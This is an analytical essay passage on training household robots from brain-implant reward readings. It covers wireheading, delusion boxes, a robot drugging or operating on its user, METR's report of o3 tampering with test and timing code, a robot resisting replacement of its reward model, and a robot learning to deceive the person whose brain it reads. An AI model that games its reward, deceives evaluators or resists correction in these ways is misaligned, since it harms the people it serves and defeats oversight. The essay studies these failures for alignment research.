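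*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes an older case of tampering that nobody had planned. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented rules and rated them by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat solved this by moving the rating code to where Eurisko couldn't change it.

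The implants' builders could similarly seal the receiver and have each implant sign its readings with a secret key, so that the robot couldn't forge them. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding the reward function is likely to work for early systems but to backfire with machines much more intelligent than people. Such a machine might break the security, get a third party to break it, or put pressure on the designers.

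A robot could also tamper with the implant or the decoder. It could hold a transmitter near Anna's head that produced the voltages the decoder reads as pleasure, or change the decoder's scale so that an ordinary cup of tea registered as 1. The builders could guard against this with a second sensor and regular calibration.

Suppose all these defences work, but the robot dissolves an opioid in Anna's tea. Her neurons fire as they did in the best moment of her calibration session. The implant records them accurately, the decoder correctly outputs a 1, and the signature is valid. The robot's objective is a high reading from a working implant, and the drug produces one. Securing the equipment may make the robot more likely to drug Anna, because that becomes the easiest remaining way to reach 1.

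| Where the robot tampers | What it does | Is the reading accurate? | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Writes in its own numbers | No | Sealed hardware, signed readings |
| Implant or decoder | Fakes voltages or changes the scale | No | A second sensor, regular calibration |
| Brain | Gives drugs or stimulation | Yes | None within the equipment |

A programmer could forbid the robot to drug anyone, but that rule could also stop it from serving tea, which contains caffeine, or bringing a painkiller to a nurse who may need one after a night shift. The rule would have to separate acceptable effects on the brain from unacceptable ones, which is the kind of judgement the implants were meant to make unnecessary. An implant that can stimulate as well as record would make the problem worse, because the robot could use it to change the reward signal directly.

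How people's readings are combined affects how many people the robots would have to drug. A few people with enormous readings might be enough if the robots maximise an uncapped sum, but they would have to drug everyone if they maximise the minimum reading.

### What rats and patients did with the current

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University noticed that rats kept returning to the place where they had received a current to the septal area, deep in the forebrain. Rats then learned to press a lever for the current. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus pressed thousands of times an hour for days, and crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever. When experimenters offered both food and current for only a limited time each day, some rats chose the current until they starved.

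The electrode's position made a large difference. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus carried on until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes in parts of the forebrain slowed sharply after four to eight hours. So a robot that stimulated the wrong place might gain little. But Yampolskiy writes that people and animals don't build up a tolerance to direct stimulation as they do to drugs. If he is right, Anna's reward signal might never fade under direct stimulation, even though it faded as she got used to her daily tea.

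A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described one such patient, known as B-19. The man reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and he protested whenever the experimenters took the device away. In a case published in 1986, a woman with a stimulator at home spent entire days using it and neglected her family and her hygiene. By the time her relatives stepped in, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

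It is doubtful how much of this was pleasure. Lever-pressing shows that an animal wants more current, and Berridge's experiments suggest that wanting can increase without liking increasing. Animals that work to turn the stimulation on will often work to turn it off too, which would be odd if it simply felt good. B-19 did report pleasure, so craving alone doesn't explain his case, but the woman's behaviour looks more like a compulsion. One or two patients are too few to support precise conclusions. Ethicists have severely criticised the early human experiments.

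An electric current can drive the signal, which is enough to create a problem for the proposal. If the implant reads wanting, the robot would get a high reward for putting Anna in the same state as the woman with the sore finger. If it reads pleasure, the robot would have to find and stimulate one of the small hotspots, and Anna would at least enjoy the result. In both cases, the robot would have no reason to let her stop the stimulation.

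### Smiles, drugs and mannequins

Two writers argued for years over a similar proposal before anyone suggested implants. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that engineers train machines to recognize human happiness, then wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would then reinforce whatever the more intelligent machines had done to cause it.

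Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that such a machine would be satisfied by a drug he called "euphoride" or by quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind acts on a model of the world and of long-term consequences. Its model would connect happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

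The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a chapter asking whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that smileys wouldn't fool a superintelligent machine, because it would recognise human expressions better than people do. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine is its own code and wouldn't be given that code to check for mistakes. He argued that by the time the machine could make the smileys, they would far outweigh a few human frowns.

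In a second message, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as we would wish. Any machine can tell a smiley from a face, but a training set of smiles, dogs and boats fits two rules equally well, one that counts smileys as smiles and one that doesn't. More computing power doesn't help a machine choose the right rule, because it lacks information about what the trainers meant. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page that links to the whole exchange, still called the smiley scenario contradictory, because it assumed a machine that was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

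Hibbard had already changed his design, and he disowned the hard-wired version. In the new design, machines would keep learning what counts as a happy human by seeking agreement from those they currently recognised as human. He argued that people understand each other's words well enough, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would classify things as they do. This is a fair answer to the smiley objection, but Yudkowsky thought it only moved the problem, since the machine could now manufacture tiny loudspeakers that expressed agreement. He also argued in *Magical Categories* that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

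Implants settle part of this dispute. A mannequin has no reward neurons, and if the builders keep a fixed register of people, the robots can't gain by attaching implants to dishes of brain tissue. However, euphoride is more effective against an implant than against a camera, because a camera might show Anna slumped on the sofa.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed him to *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), in which machines value long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. That paper also gives the dead the lowest possible happiness score so that machines wouldn't kill unhappy people. Powell replied that he cared about what people said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard answered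 that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, and that most people wouldn't see long-term life satisfaction in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on.

Hibbard's answer relies on how people would judge the life in front of them. It doesn't work for a robot that maximises a live brain signal, because the robot never uses that judgement. By the time of the *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI* in 2012, Hibbard accepted that newer papers had shown problems with agents whose reward comes from outside, and he was working on a different kind of objective.

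### The delusion box and the surgeon

One of those papers was by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined an agent with a *delusion box*, a device that rewrites its observations before it receives them:

o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is the observation the environment sends, o is what the agent receives, and d is a program that the agent chooses. A reinforcement learner would use the box because it could choose a d that always outputs a reward of 1, while its average reward without the box would be below 1. Agents that seek a particular goal or try to predict their observations would use it too. An agent that seeks knowledge might not, because it can learn little from observations that it programmed itself.

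Ring and Orseau wrote these arguments formally, but Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that they are not complete proofs. They also concern ideal agents that maximise reward by definition. Still, they explain why a deluded robot might be dangerous as well as useless. Once its reward is fixed at the maximum, the robot can only improve its chance of keeping that reward. Under reasonable conditions, it therefore behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, and it would treat Anna mainly as someone who might unplug it.

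The delusion box is a way of tampering with the receiver. Armstrong's examples are about the person, and they apply to robots that try to learn what people want. In *Pascal’s mugging in reward learning*, the robot considers surgery that would make Anna pursue some new aim single-mindedly. It is nearly certain that the surgery would override her real wants. But it keeps a small probability, ε, for the theory that she is rational throughout and that the new aim is what she wants if it operates. Let V be the value of serving her ordinary wants and Ω the value of the most rewarding aim the robot could give her. Slightly simplified, it operates if

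ε × Ω > V

Suppose V is 10, ε is one in a thousand and Ω is a million. Surgery then scores 1,000, which is more than V, so the robot operates. The surgery could give the person an aim as simple as not eating, which they could satisfy far more completely than an unaltered person can satisfy ordinary wants. Armstrong thinks designers might prevent this by putting all possible rewards on a common scale, but he isn't sure that would always work.

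Armstrong also found a version that doesn't depend on long odds. Anna wants to leave the biscuit tin shut, but by the noisy-choice formula she opens it on 27 per cent of afternoons. If a shut tin is worth 1, she averages 0.73. A robot that knew exactly what she wanted could raise this to 1 by operating on her so that she never gave in. Most people would refuse such an operation because they value being themselves and not being forced. The robot would refrain if its account of Anna gave those values enough weight, but he found it hard to see how to write them as a reward.

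### Whether a trained robot would want the reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the assumption behind most of these arguments. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. A robot trained this way learns to seek tidy floors and has no particular reason to press the button that delivers the reward. If it can foresee that pressing the button would change its aims, it has a reason not to, because it would then stop tidying.

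Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly after each reward, without a model of the world. He grants that AIXI, a mathematical ideal that maximises reward by definition, would wirehead, but he doubts that trained systems resemble it. The theorems that guarantee a learner will find the best policy assume that it tries everything, which a real robot couldn't do without soon destroying itself.

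This is a good reason to doubt that Anna's robot would suddenly open its own receiver, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would drug her, because it can get there in small steps. It makes her tea stronger, and the reading goes up a little. Then it adds sugar, later a dash of rum, and eventually one of the nurse's sleeping pills. Each step brings slightly more reward than the one before, so the algorithm strengthens it, and the robot never has to think about reward. Its reluctance to change its own aims doesn't protect Anna either, because drugging her doesn't change those aims.

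Turner also notes that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. A household robot that makes tea, cooks dinner and keeps quiet for the nurse would have that kind of training.

Some trained models already interfere with how people score them. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make programs run faster, sometimes tampered with the code that timed or checked them. Training may have taught the model to get tests to pass by any available means, so this doesn't refute Turner. But the users still had slow programs, and Anna would be affected the same way whether her robot sought the reading itself or had only learned habits that raised it.

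### Robots that plan and keep learning

Byrnes thinks mostly about agents that plan with a model of the world and keep learning while in use. He expects such an agent to want noticeable things that have tended to come just before reward, and he agrees with Turner that it doesn't primarily seek the reward signal itself. If people reward it by pressing a red button on the wall, it will probably want it pressed and try to control the button. It won't necessarily break open the wall and short the wire behind the button. But if it ever did, its learned values would change, and from then on it would seek out the wire, much like an addict.

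Just before a good reading, Anna's shoulders drop and her breathing slows. A planning robot might therefore ignore the receiver's wiring and look for the quickest way to relax her, which could be a sedative. In a related example from Byrnes, an AI rewarded for its user's health holds him prisoner and forces him to exercise forever on pain of death. This isn't wireheading, because the sensors and the reward are working as designed.

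His point about addiction is worrying for a system with many robots. Suppose a million robots share what they learn, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of accidentally finding a way to fake its reward. The chance that at least one succeeds on the first day is about 63 per cent, and the rest can then copy it.

Byrnes accepts that a well-guarded button could keep an agent working for a time, and mentions storing the reward in an underground bunker with no network connection. He compares this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and making them work for the next. He thinks it would delay a catastrophe, but the agent would still want the button. An implant is harder to guard than a bunker because Anna carries hers everywhere she goes.

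### Judging plans by today's standard

Designers could instead change how a planning robot scores the futures it imagines. Such a robot usually predicts the reward it would receive in each future, but it could apply its present reward function to the events it predicts. Suppose one plan brings Anna tea and another writes a 1 into the receiver. The usual method scores the second plan higher. With the other method, the robot gives the second plan 0 because it predicts that Anna will get no tea.

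In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this with his own refusal to wirehead. He judges a future of constant stimulation by what he cares about now, such as his health and his relations with other people. The method needs an accurate model of the world, but he doesn't think this counts against it, since an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as shooting himself because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

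A robot that maximises the live signal can judge its plans by its present reward function. This protects the receiver and the implant from tampering, but not Anna's brain. The function in effect rewards the robot when Anna's reward neurons fire. The robot predicts that an opioid will make them fire, so a plan to drug her still scores well.

The method works better when researchers train a reward model on recordings from volunteers. The model then scores the situation without using signals from Anna's own neurons. But its training data may not include drugged people, so it could mistake a drugged Anna's stillness for contentment. Adding recordings of volunteers under opioids would make matters worse, because their reward signals would be high and the model would learn that drugging people is good. The researchers would have to label those recordings by hand.

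A robot that judges outcomes by its current reward function may also resist improvements to that function. Suppose the builders find a fault in the decoder and want to install a new reward model. The robot scores the future with the old model, which rates the replacement as a mistake, so the robot has a reason to prevent it.

### Treating the signal as evidence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, using human behaviour as evidence of them. The design that treats Anna's brain readings as evidence of what she wants applies the same idea, and it removes much of the robot's incentive to tamper with the readings.

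In the earlier example, the robot began with even odds that Anna wanted tea, and a high reading raised the probability to 75 per cent. On the same figures, the robot expects a high reading 40 per cent of the time, and a low one would reduce the probability to one third. The average is

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5

An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't plan to become more confident in a particular conclusion by arranging to see evidence for it. If the robot drugs Anna, it knows her reading will be high whatever she wants, so it learns no more from the reading about whether she wants tea than it would from a faulty decoder.

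The protection depends on the robot's model of what causes the readings. If the model leaves out the effects of opioids, the robot will treat a reading of 1 from a drugged Anna as strong evidence that she loves whatever was in the cup. The builders must therefore give the robot a good account of which influences make a reading misleading. They can leave more of the details to the robot than they could with a written ban on drugs, because the robot can combine the readings with what Anna says when she is sober.

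Armstrong's surgeon is a harder problem for this design because surgery changes what Anna wants as well as the evidence about it. If the robot aims to satisfy whatever she will want later, it does better by making her want things that are easy to provide. If it aims to satisfy what she wants now, it will go on making tea after she has switched to coffee. The robot needs to know which changes of mind are really hers, and it can't learn that from the implant or Bayes' rule.

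### Misleading the person whose brain it reads

AE Studio, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, has proposed a method it calls reinforcement learning from neural feedback. In an online discussion of its plans, the company said it was very sympathetic to concerns about wireheading. It hopes brain signals will help an AI system understand what people intend, but it conceded that the same signals could help the system trick the person evaluating it. The company believes this already happens to a lesser extent with current methods and that future methods will have to account for it.

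The concession is significant because AE Studio wants to build the technology. The kind of tampering it describes needs neither drugs nor surgery. Suppose the robot has broken Anna's vase and has to explain why the vase is gone. From thousands of earlier conversations, it has learned which of its sentences were followed by an error signal in her brain, so it can choose an explanation that she won't question. Ordinary feedback would teach it this slowly, because it would learn only from the lies she noticed and complained about. The implant would also register the doubts she kept to herself.

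## Whether a life with high reward is a good life

Even with perfect implants and robots that never tamper, Anna could end up worse off, because reward may be the wrong thing to maximise. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). A friendship may be good for Anna in this way even if it brings her nothing else, whereas a pay rise is good for her because of what it buys.

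Butlin built a test on this idea in 2021. A set of someone's values is a good target for alignment only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from those values would be good for that person. The test is hard to pass because it concerns high scores. On ordinary days Anna's reward probably rises and falls with her well-being, since both are lower on a day of toothache than on a day at the beach. But a robot that maximises her reward looks for days unlike any she has had, and on those days her reward may no longer match her well-being. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that people, too, tend to maximise a stand-in for something they value once the stand-in becomes their main aim. A woman who starts counting her steps for her health may go out on a sprained ankle to reach 10,000.

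### Three accounts of well-being

Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into three types in 1984. Most philosophers still use his division, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest. Desire-fulfilment theorists think it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

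A hedonist could accept reward as the target if the implant measured pleasure. But much of the electrode evidence concerns prediction errors and wanting, and a hedonist wouldn't accept either as the target, even if the implant measured it perfectly.

Desire theories fit the proposal less well, because many desires are about things that happen out of a person's sight. Anna wants her sister in another city to recover from an illness. If the sister recovers and nobody tells Anna, her desire is fulfilled but her reading doesn't change. If the sister is still ill and the robot tells Anna that her sister has recovered, the reading goes up but the desire remains unfulfilled.

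Butlin uses a list of objective goods as a rough check on any target. The list contains pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and *perfectionist goods* such as knowledge, achievement, developing one's abilities and excellence in work or play. People who reject objective list theories can use the check too, since a life without friends or achievements is usually neither happy nor what the person wanted.

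### What a rewarding life might contain

To apply the test, Butlin first has to define a person's reward function. In reinforcement learning, a reward function defines the best behaviour, which is whatever collects the most reward, and describes the feedback that the learner gets. Butlin bases his definition on the second role. He defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. He specifies "innate" because values that a person has already learned also influence what she learns next.

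By this definition, food, sex and some social interactions have positive reward, and injury and illness have negative reward. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships aren't included, because people have to learn to value them. If Anna had grown up somewhere else, she would have learned to value different things, but from the same innate starting point. In that sense, her reward function describes her most fundamental values.

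Butlin gives two reasons for optimism that a life with high reward would be good, although reward may seem a poor basis for a whole life. The first depends on people getting high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships. If they do, a life with high reward would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering, and would presumably be happy.

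That supposition needs evidence. An innate social reward has to respond to something the brain can detect, such as a warm voice, a smile or the belief that one is liked. A robot could speak to Anna in a warm voice, and a skilled enough robot could make her believe it likes her. She would then get the reward of friendship from a machine with no affection for her. The supposition is more likely to hold in a world where only friends behave like friends, and household robots that learn from social reward would make such a world less likely.

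His second reason concerns the perfectionist goods, which he thinks are the ones most likely to be missing. Psychologists argue that people have *intrinsic motivation* to learn, explore, play and achieve goals, meaning they do these things for their own sake. Some researchers partly explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. In a simple version, the reward is the drop in a person's errors since last time. When Anna's wrong notes on the trumpet fall from 40 to 30 per cent, she gets a reward of 10. She gets no reward from a tune she has already mastered, or from a concerto so hard that she still misses 90 per cent of the notes. A robot that maximised this reward would keep giving her music just beyond her ability, as a good teacher does.

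This is a better result than most people would expect from a reward signal, and it would include knowledge and the development of abilities. Achievement is less certain, because beginners improve faster than experts. The robot might move Anna from the trumpet to chess and then to Portuguese, each time as soon as her progress slowed. She would learn a great deal but never become good enough at the trumpet to give a concert. Butlin suggests that other innate rewards may account for the rest of intrinsic motivation, and that a life with high reward would then also involve achievement and excellence. That would depend on what those rewards are and how strong they are compared with the pleasure of starting something new.

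### Where reward comes from

Butlin's reasons for pessimism begin with the question of where a learner ends and its environment begins. Anna's brain works out from taste, sight and touch how rewarding an event is and produces the reward signal itself, whereas in the usual picture of reinforcement learning, reward is an input from outside. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* cites a warning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, against equating the learner with the whole animal, because the process that issues the rewards is inside the animal's head. Singh et al. (2010) therefore split the environment into an external part and an internal part, with all reward coming from the internal part.

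Barto later concluded that the learner in this theory is like a homunculus, a little person inside the mind. If he is right, most of Anna's brain belongs to the learner's environment, and her life has high reward if that part of her brain keeps producing strong reward signals, as it could under brain stimulation.

If we draw the boundary at Anna's skin instead, reward depends on events such as eating and being with friends. Stimulating her brain then produces a false signal of reward, much as holding a thermometer over a match gives a false reading of the room. This view is more favorable to reward functions as a target, but it doesn't help the case for implants, because an electrode records the signal and not the event. Even a perfect recording of the signal would be the same for Anna's dinner and a perfect imitation of it, so the proposal has a weakness that Butlin's target may lack.

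Pleasure causes a second difficulty. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, every very pleasant life has high reward, including one spent in a simulation. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward. Butlin leaves open which of these is true. A hedonist would want pleasure and reward to be the same, so that maximising one would maximise the other, while anyone who thinks real relationships matter would hope they are different.

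People may also not have reward functions in the required sense. Most researchers accept that the brain learns values through several systems, and if these use different reward functions, "Anna's reward" doesn't refer to one thing. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn values and make choices. That would undermine the optimistic case too, because there would be no reward function for a life to score highly on. The builders could still record a signal that rose when Anna ate and fell when she burnt her hand, but they could no longer argue that it represents her most fundamental values.

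Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a related doubt. It argues that reward is better understood as something that changes the agent receiving it than as a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are. Turner was writing about artificial agents, but if the brain's signal works similarly, it resembles the ticks in a child's exercise book. The ticks help her learn arithmetic, but a parent who wanted her to have a good education wouldn't try to maximise the number of ticks.

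### Four lives

In 1974 Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was floating in a tank. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Butlin therefore recommends being wary of any target that gives high scores to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. A live brain reading gives a high score to a good enough simulation, so the robot would have a reason to put Anna in the tank.

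A hedonist can answer that people may refuse the machine only because they are attached to the lives they have. Anna could imagine learning that her present life is a simulation and that she can wake up to a less pleasant real one. If she hesitates, contact with reality isn't all she cares about. This weakens the intuition against the machine, but someone who defends the implants this way still has to show that hedonism is true and that the implant's reading measures pleasure.

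An addict is a harder case for a hedonist to accept. Tom, a friend of Anna's, takes an opioid every day and wishes he didn't want it. If the drug is ruining his life, his readings will eventually fall, and a robot with a high enough discount factor will help him stop, as it would treat Anna's shoulder. But the robot could also get him a clean, reliable supply. If his readings then averaged 0.4 a day, and would average 0.3 after a miserable withdrawal, no discount factor would make the robot help him quit. His wish to be free of the drug affects the total only through the unhappiness it causes him, so the robot can raise the total by distracting him from it.

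Desire theorists have to decide which of Tom's desires count. Parfit described someone who gives you an addictive drug and then supplies it every morning, when you want it badly. This would fulfill a strong desire every day, but few people would think it had improved their lives. The example suggests giving more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole, which in Tom's case means quitting. A pleasure decoder might help him if he had stopped enjoying the drug, since the reading would be low despite his craving, but it would be no use to an addict who still enjoyed it.

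The third life belongs to a man who enjoys seeing other people humiliated. The robot circulates an embarrassing video of the night nurse among people she will never meet. His reading rises by 0.6 and hers doesn't change, so the sum rises by 0.6. A desire theorist can say that the video harms her without her knowing it, because she wants people to respect her, but the implants can't detect this harm.

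Butlin's test doesn't rule the video out either, because it covers only whether a life is good for the person who lives it. On a hedonist view, the man's life has improved. An objective list theorist may disagree, since virtue is on the list, but the man's lack of virtue isn't the main thing wrong with what the robot did. A target could pass the test for every individual and still give a robot reason to be cruel. Dale and Saad make a similar point about preferences in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They think it far from obvious that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences, because some people are sociopaths or sadists.

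Finally, suppose a mother spends six years looking after a seriously ill son. Her readings average 0.1 a day, and they would average 0.3 if a paid carer did most of the work. A robot that served only her would try to draw her away from him. If the son also has an implant and his readings are 0.5 with his mother and 0.2 with the carer, the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so the robot supports her. It does so because of his readings, as the total does not measure her commitment to caring for him. If a better carer could raise his readings with a carer to 0.45, the total would be 0.75 and the robot would try to replace her.

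The three theories differ on whether those years made her life worse. A hedonist would say they did, while a desire theorist might not, because what she wants most is for her son to do well. An objective list theorist could count the relationship itself as good for her. Even if the hedonist is right, the robot shouldn't override her, because people are entitled to give up some of their own well-being for someone they love. Butlin's test can't detect this kind of failure, in which a robot makes a person's life better against her will.

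### Considered preferences

One alternative is to aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This works well for the addict and the mother, because he would presumably still want to quit and she would still want to look after her son.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats such informed preferences as a partial solution. They work when a person changes her mind because she has learned something. But preferences also drift, change because people decide to live differently, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In such cases we can't call the later preferences better informed, so information doesn't determine which ones a robot should serve. If Tom came to identify with his addiction, his earlier and later selves would want opposite things, and both might have thought carefully.

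Some preferences are also incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal. A robot that has to assign a number to each option would have to invent an answer, and might then steer her towards it.

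They argue that these problems arise because preferences aren't basic. On their account, a person first evaluates her options with concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. A single reward number leaves out these evaluations and her reasons for weighing them as she did. It also leaves out history, such as the housemates' promise to give the nurse quiet afternoons, unless an engineer has included the promise in the state.

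For small decisions this may not matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing a kind of tea is such a task, and an implant that read the right signal could help with it. They object to a machine that optimises reward across a person's whole life. Giving it a separate reward function for each setting wouldn't be enough, because a machine that adds up its reward across settings has an incentive to move people into the ones where reward is easy to earn. Anna's robot might talk her out of asking for dinner if making tea earned it more reward for less work.

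### Norms that people can agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles instead of preferences. For a general assistant, the standard is what people would expect of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. It helps the user understand a hard choice and leaves the choice to them. It puts the user's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse an order to hurt someone.

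They think current training already does something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would make their own lives better, so the ratings are evidence about a standard that people share.

The table applies the different targets to the four lives.

| Life | Robot that maximises the reading | Robot that follows considered preferences | Robot that acts as a good assistant |
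|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Connects Anna | Connects her only if she would agree on reflection | Explains the choice and leaves it to her |
| Addict | Keeps supplying the drug | Helps Tom quit | Helps Tom quit without forcing him |
| Humiliation | Circulates more videos | Does the same if the man would still want it on reflection | Refuses |
| Parent | Draws the mother away if that raises the total | Supports her | Supports her and offers her some rest |

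The difference is clearest with humiliation. More information and reflection might change the man's mind, but they might only make him better at being cruel. The good assistant refuses either way, because its standard includes the interests of people it doesn't work for.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and where negotiation isn't practical, they would accept standards people would hypothetically agree to. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's good and bad outcomes. This is plausible for a rule against humiliating people, which most could accept without measuring how much anyone enjoys the humiliation. It is less plausible where people dispute the norm itself, such as how far an assistant should go to stop an adult from harming himself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that many social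 norms are oppressive. A household might agree that the mother should do all the caring because mothers always have, and a robot that learned that household's norms would help to keep her in that role.

### What a defender of reward can say

The best defence of reward starts from that last example. People can learn to endorse a life that is bad for them, and can come to want little because they have never had much. Their reflective judgements and the norms around them are then wrong in the same way. It is harder to talk someone out of hunger, pain or loneliness. If the mother has persuaded herself that she doesn't mind being exhausted, her implant may still register the exhaustion, and she doesn't have to win a negotiation before the signal appears.

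*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the same point about earlier goals with an invented case. An AI system serves the wants that a man called Derek had at the start, so it gets him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. He is then unhappy as a poet, and his life scores −10 at every step when judged by his current wants. This score is not a brain signal, but an accurate implant might detect the same unhappiness. The paper acknowledges that judging by current wants also has limitations, but it describes keeping someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has as undesirable.

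A defender of implants can also point out that people choose some things for their own sake and others as means to something else, and Marklund and colleagues suspect it may be too difficult for future AI systems to separate the two perfectly. But it may be just as difficult to separate innate reward from learned value with an implant. And because the dopamine response adjusts to recent rewards, a person who has had few rewards for years might still give normal readings.

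These arguments support paying attention to reward more than they support maximising it. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx recommends treating reward signals as information about what he calls basic value, not as basic value itself. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates how strongly a person is motivated. His example is Kurt, who pursues holiness above everything else. We can explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing is holy. He says it is a further question whether anything makes Kurt's values accurate, so even a perfect measure of basic value wouldn't show that Kurt's life was good.

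A defender who accepts this can still keep the implant as a source of evidence for a robot that acts as a good assistant. After months of low readings, Derek's robot would ask him whether he still wanted to write poetry, and he might be relieved to be asked. The mother's robot would also ask about her low readings. She might answer that she knows she is tired, wants to go on looking after her son, and would like some help at night.

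## Consent, privacy and law

Derek's robot could detect his low readings only if he had a sensor in his head. Most people who have given researchers such recordings were patients who needed electrodes anyway, and the ethical case for the research depends on that.

### Operations for patients and for everyone else

Ethics boards can approve the kind of research that *Conflicting Interests and New Frontiers* describes because it adds little to the risk of the patient's treatment. In *Directional Influence between the Human Amygdala and Orbitofrontal Cortex*, medical considerations alone determined whether and where three people with epilepsy had electrodes implanted. In *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, another study of epilepsy patients, the research didn't interfere with the recordings the doctors needed, and patients could withdraw at any time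 without affecting their care.

The implant proposal can't meet these conditions, because surgeons would operate on Anna only to read her reward signals. Withdrawing would also be harder for her. An epilepsy patient can stop playing the game, but Anna would need a second operation to remove her electrode.

Ethics boards let healthy people accept some risk for the benefit of others, as in early drug trials, so they could conceivably approve implants for healthy volunteers. But a board would probably want years of safety data from patients, a device that surgeons can remove safely, and evidence that a sensor on the scalp or in the nose couldn't do the same job. It would also have to ask whether people were volunteering because they needed the money.

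A researcher can feel uneasy even when consent is valid. In *The human brain*, Qasim (2023) recalls an epilepsy patient sweating through the third experiment he had given her that day and promising that she could do it. She had consented and was determined to contribute, and he was following the rules, but he felt bad. Her session at least had an end, whereas Anna's implant would record for as long as the robots ran.

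The company that makes an implant may also fail while people still have the device in their bodies. Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave blind people limited artificial vision. When it ran short of money, it left more than 350 people with implants it would no longer repair or upgrade. NeuroVista tested a brain implant that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. After the company ran out of money, one woman had to have her implant removed, although she wanted to keep it.

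If Anna's supplier failed, she could be left with an electrode in her brain that no longer worked, while robots continued to learn from other people. The builders could set aside money before the first operation to pay for repairs and removal, and publish the specifications so that another company could take over. These steps would make each implant more expensive, but without them Anna would depend on the company staying in business for the rest of her life.

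### Reactions that nobody chose to send

Anna can't control her reactions the way she can keep a vote secret or decide not to cast it. The implant sends only a number, but its timing can reveal attraction, fear or prejudice. Suppose her reading dips whenever a delivery driver of a particular ethnicity comes to the door. She is ashamed of this and would never ask for different drivers, but the robot learns to send these ones away. If her reading jumps when a housemate's boyfriend comes in, the robot has an incentive to invite him more often, and anyone who compares the readings with the doorbell camera can work out why it jumped.

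This makes it hard for Anna to give informed consent. When she signs the form, she doesn't know what she will react to over the next ten years, or what a better decoder might extract from the same recordings.

Anna may also try to control her thoughts. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, fears that workers with brain sensors will avoid thinking about things that could upset their employers, such as organising a union. The Royal Society warns that the prospect of constant observation may itself change people's behaviour and affect their well-being. Both effects would harm Anna and damage the training signal. For example, if the implant made her anxious, her readings would fall regardless of what the robot did.

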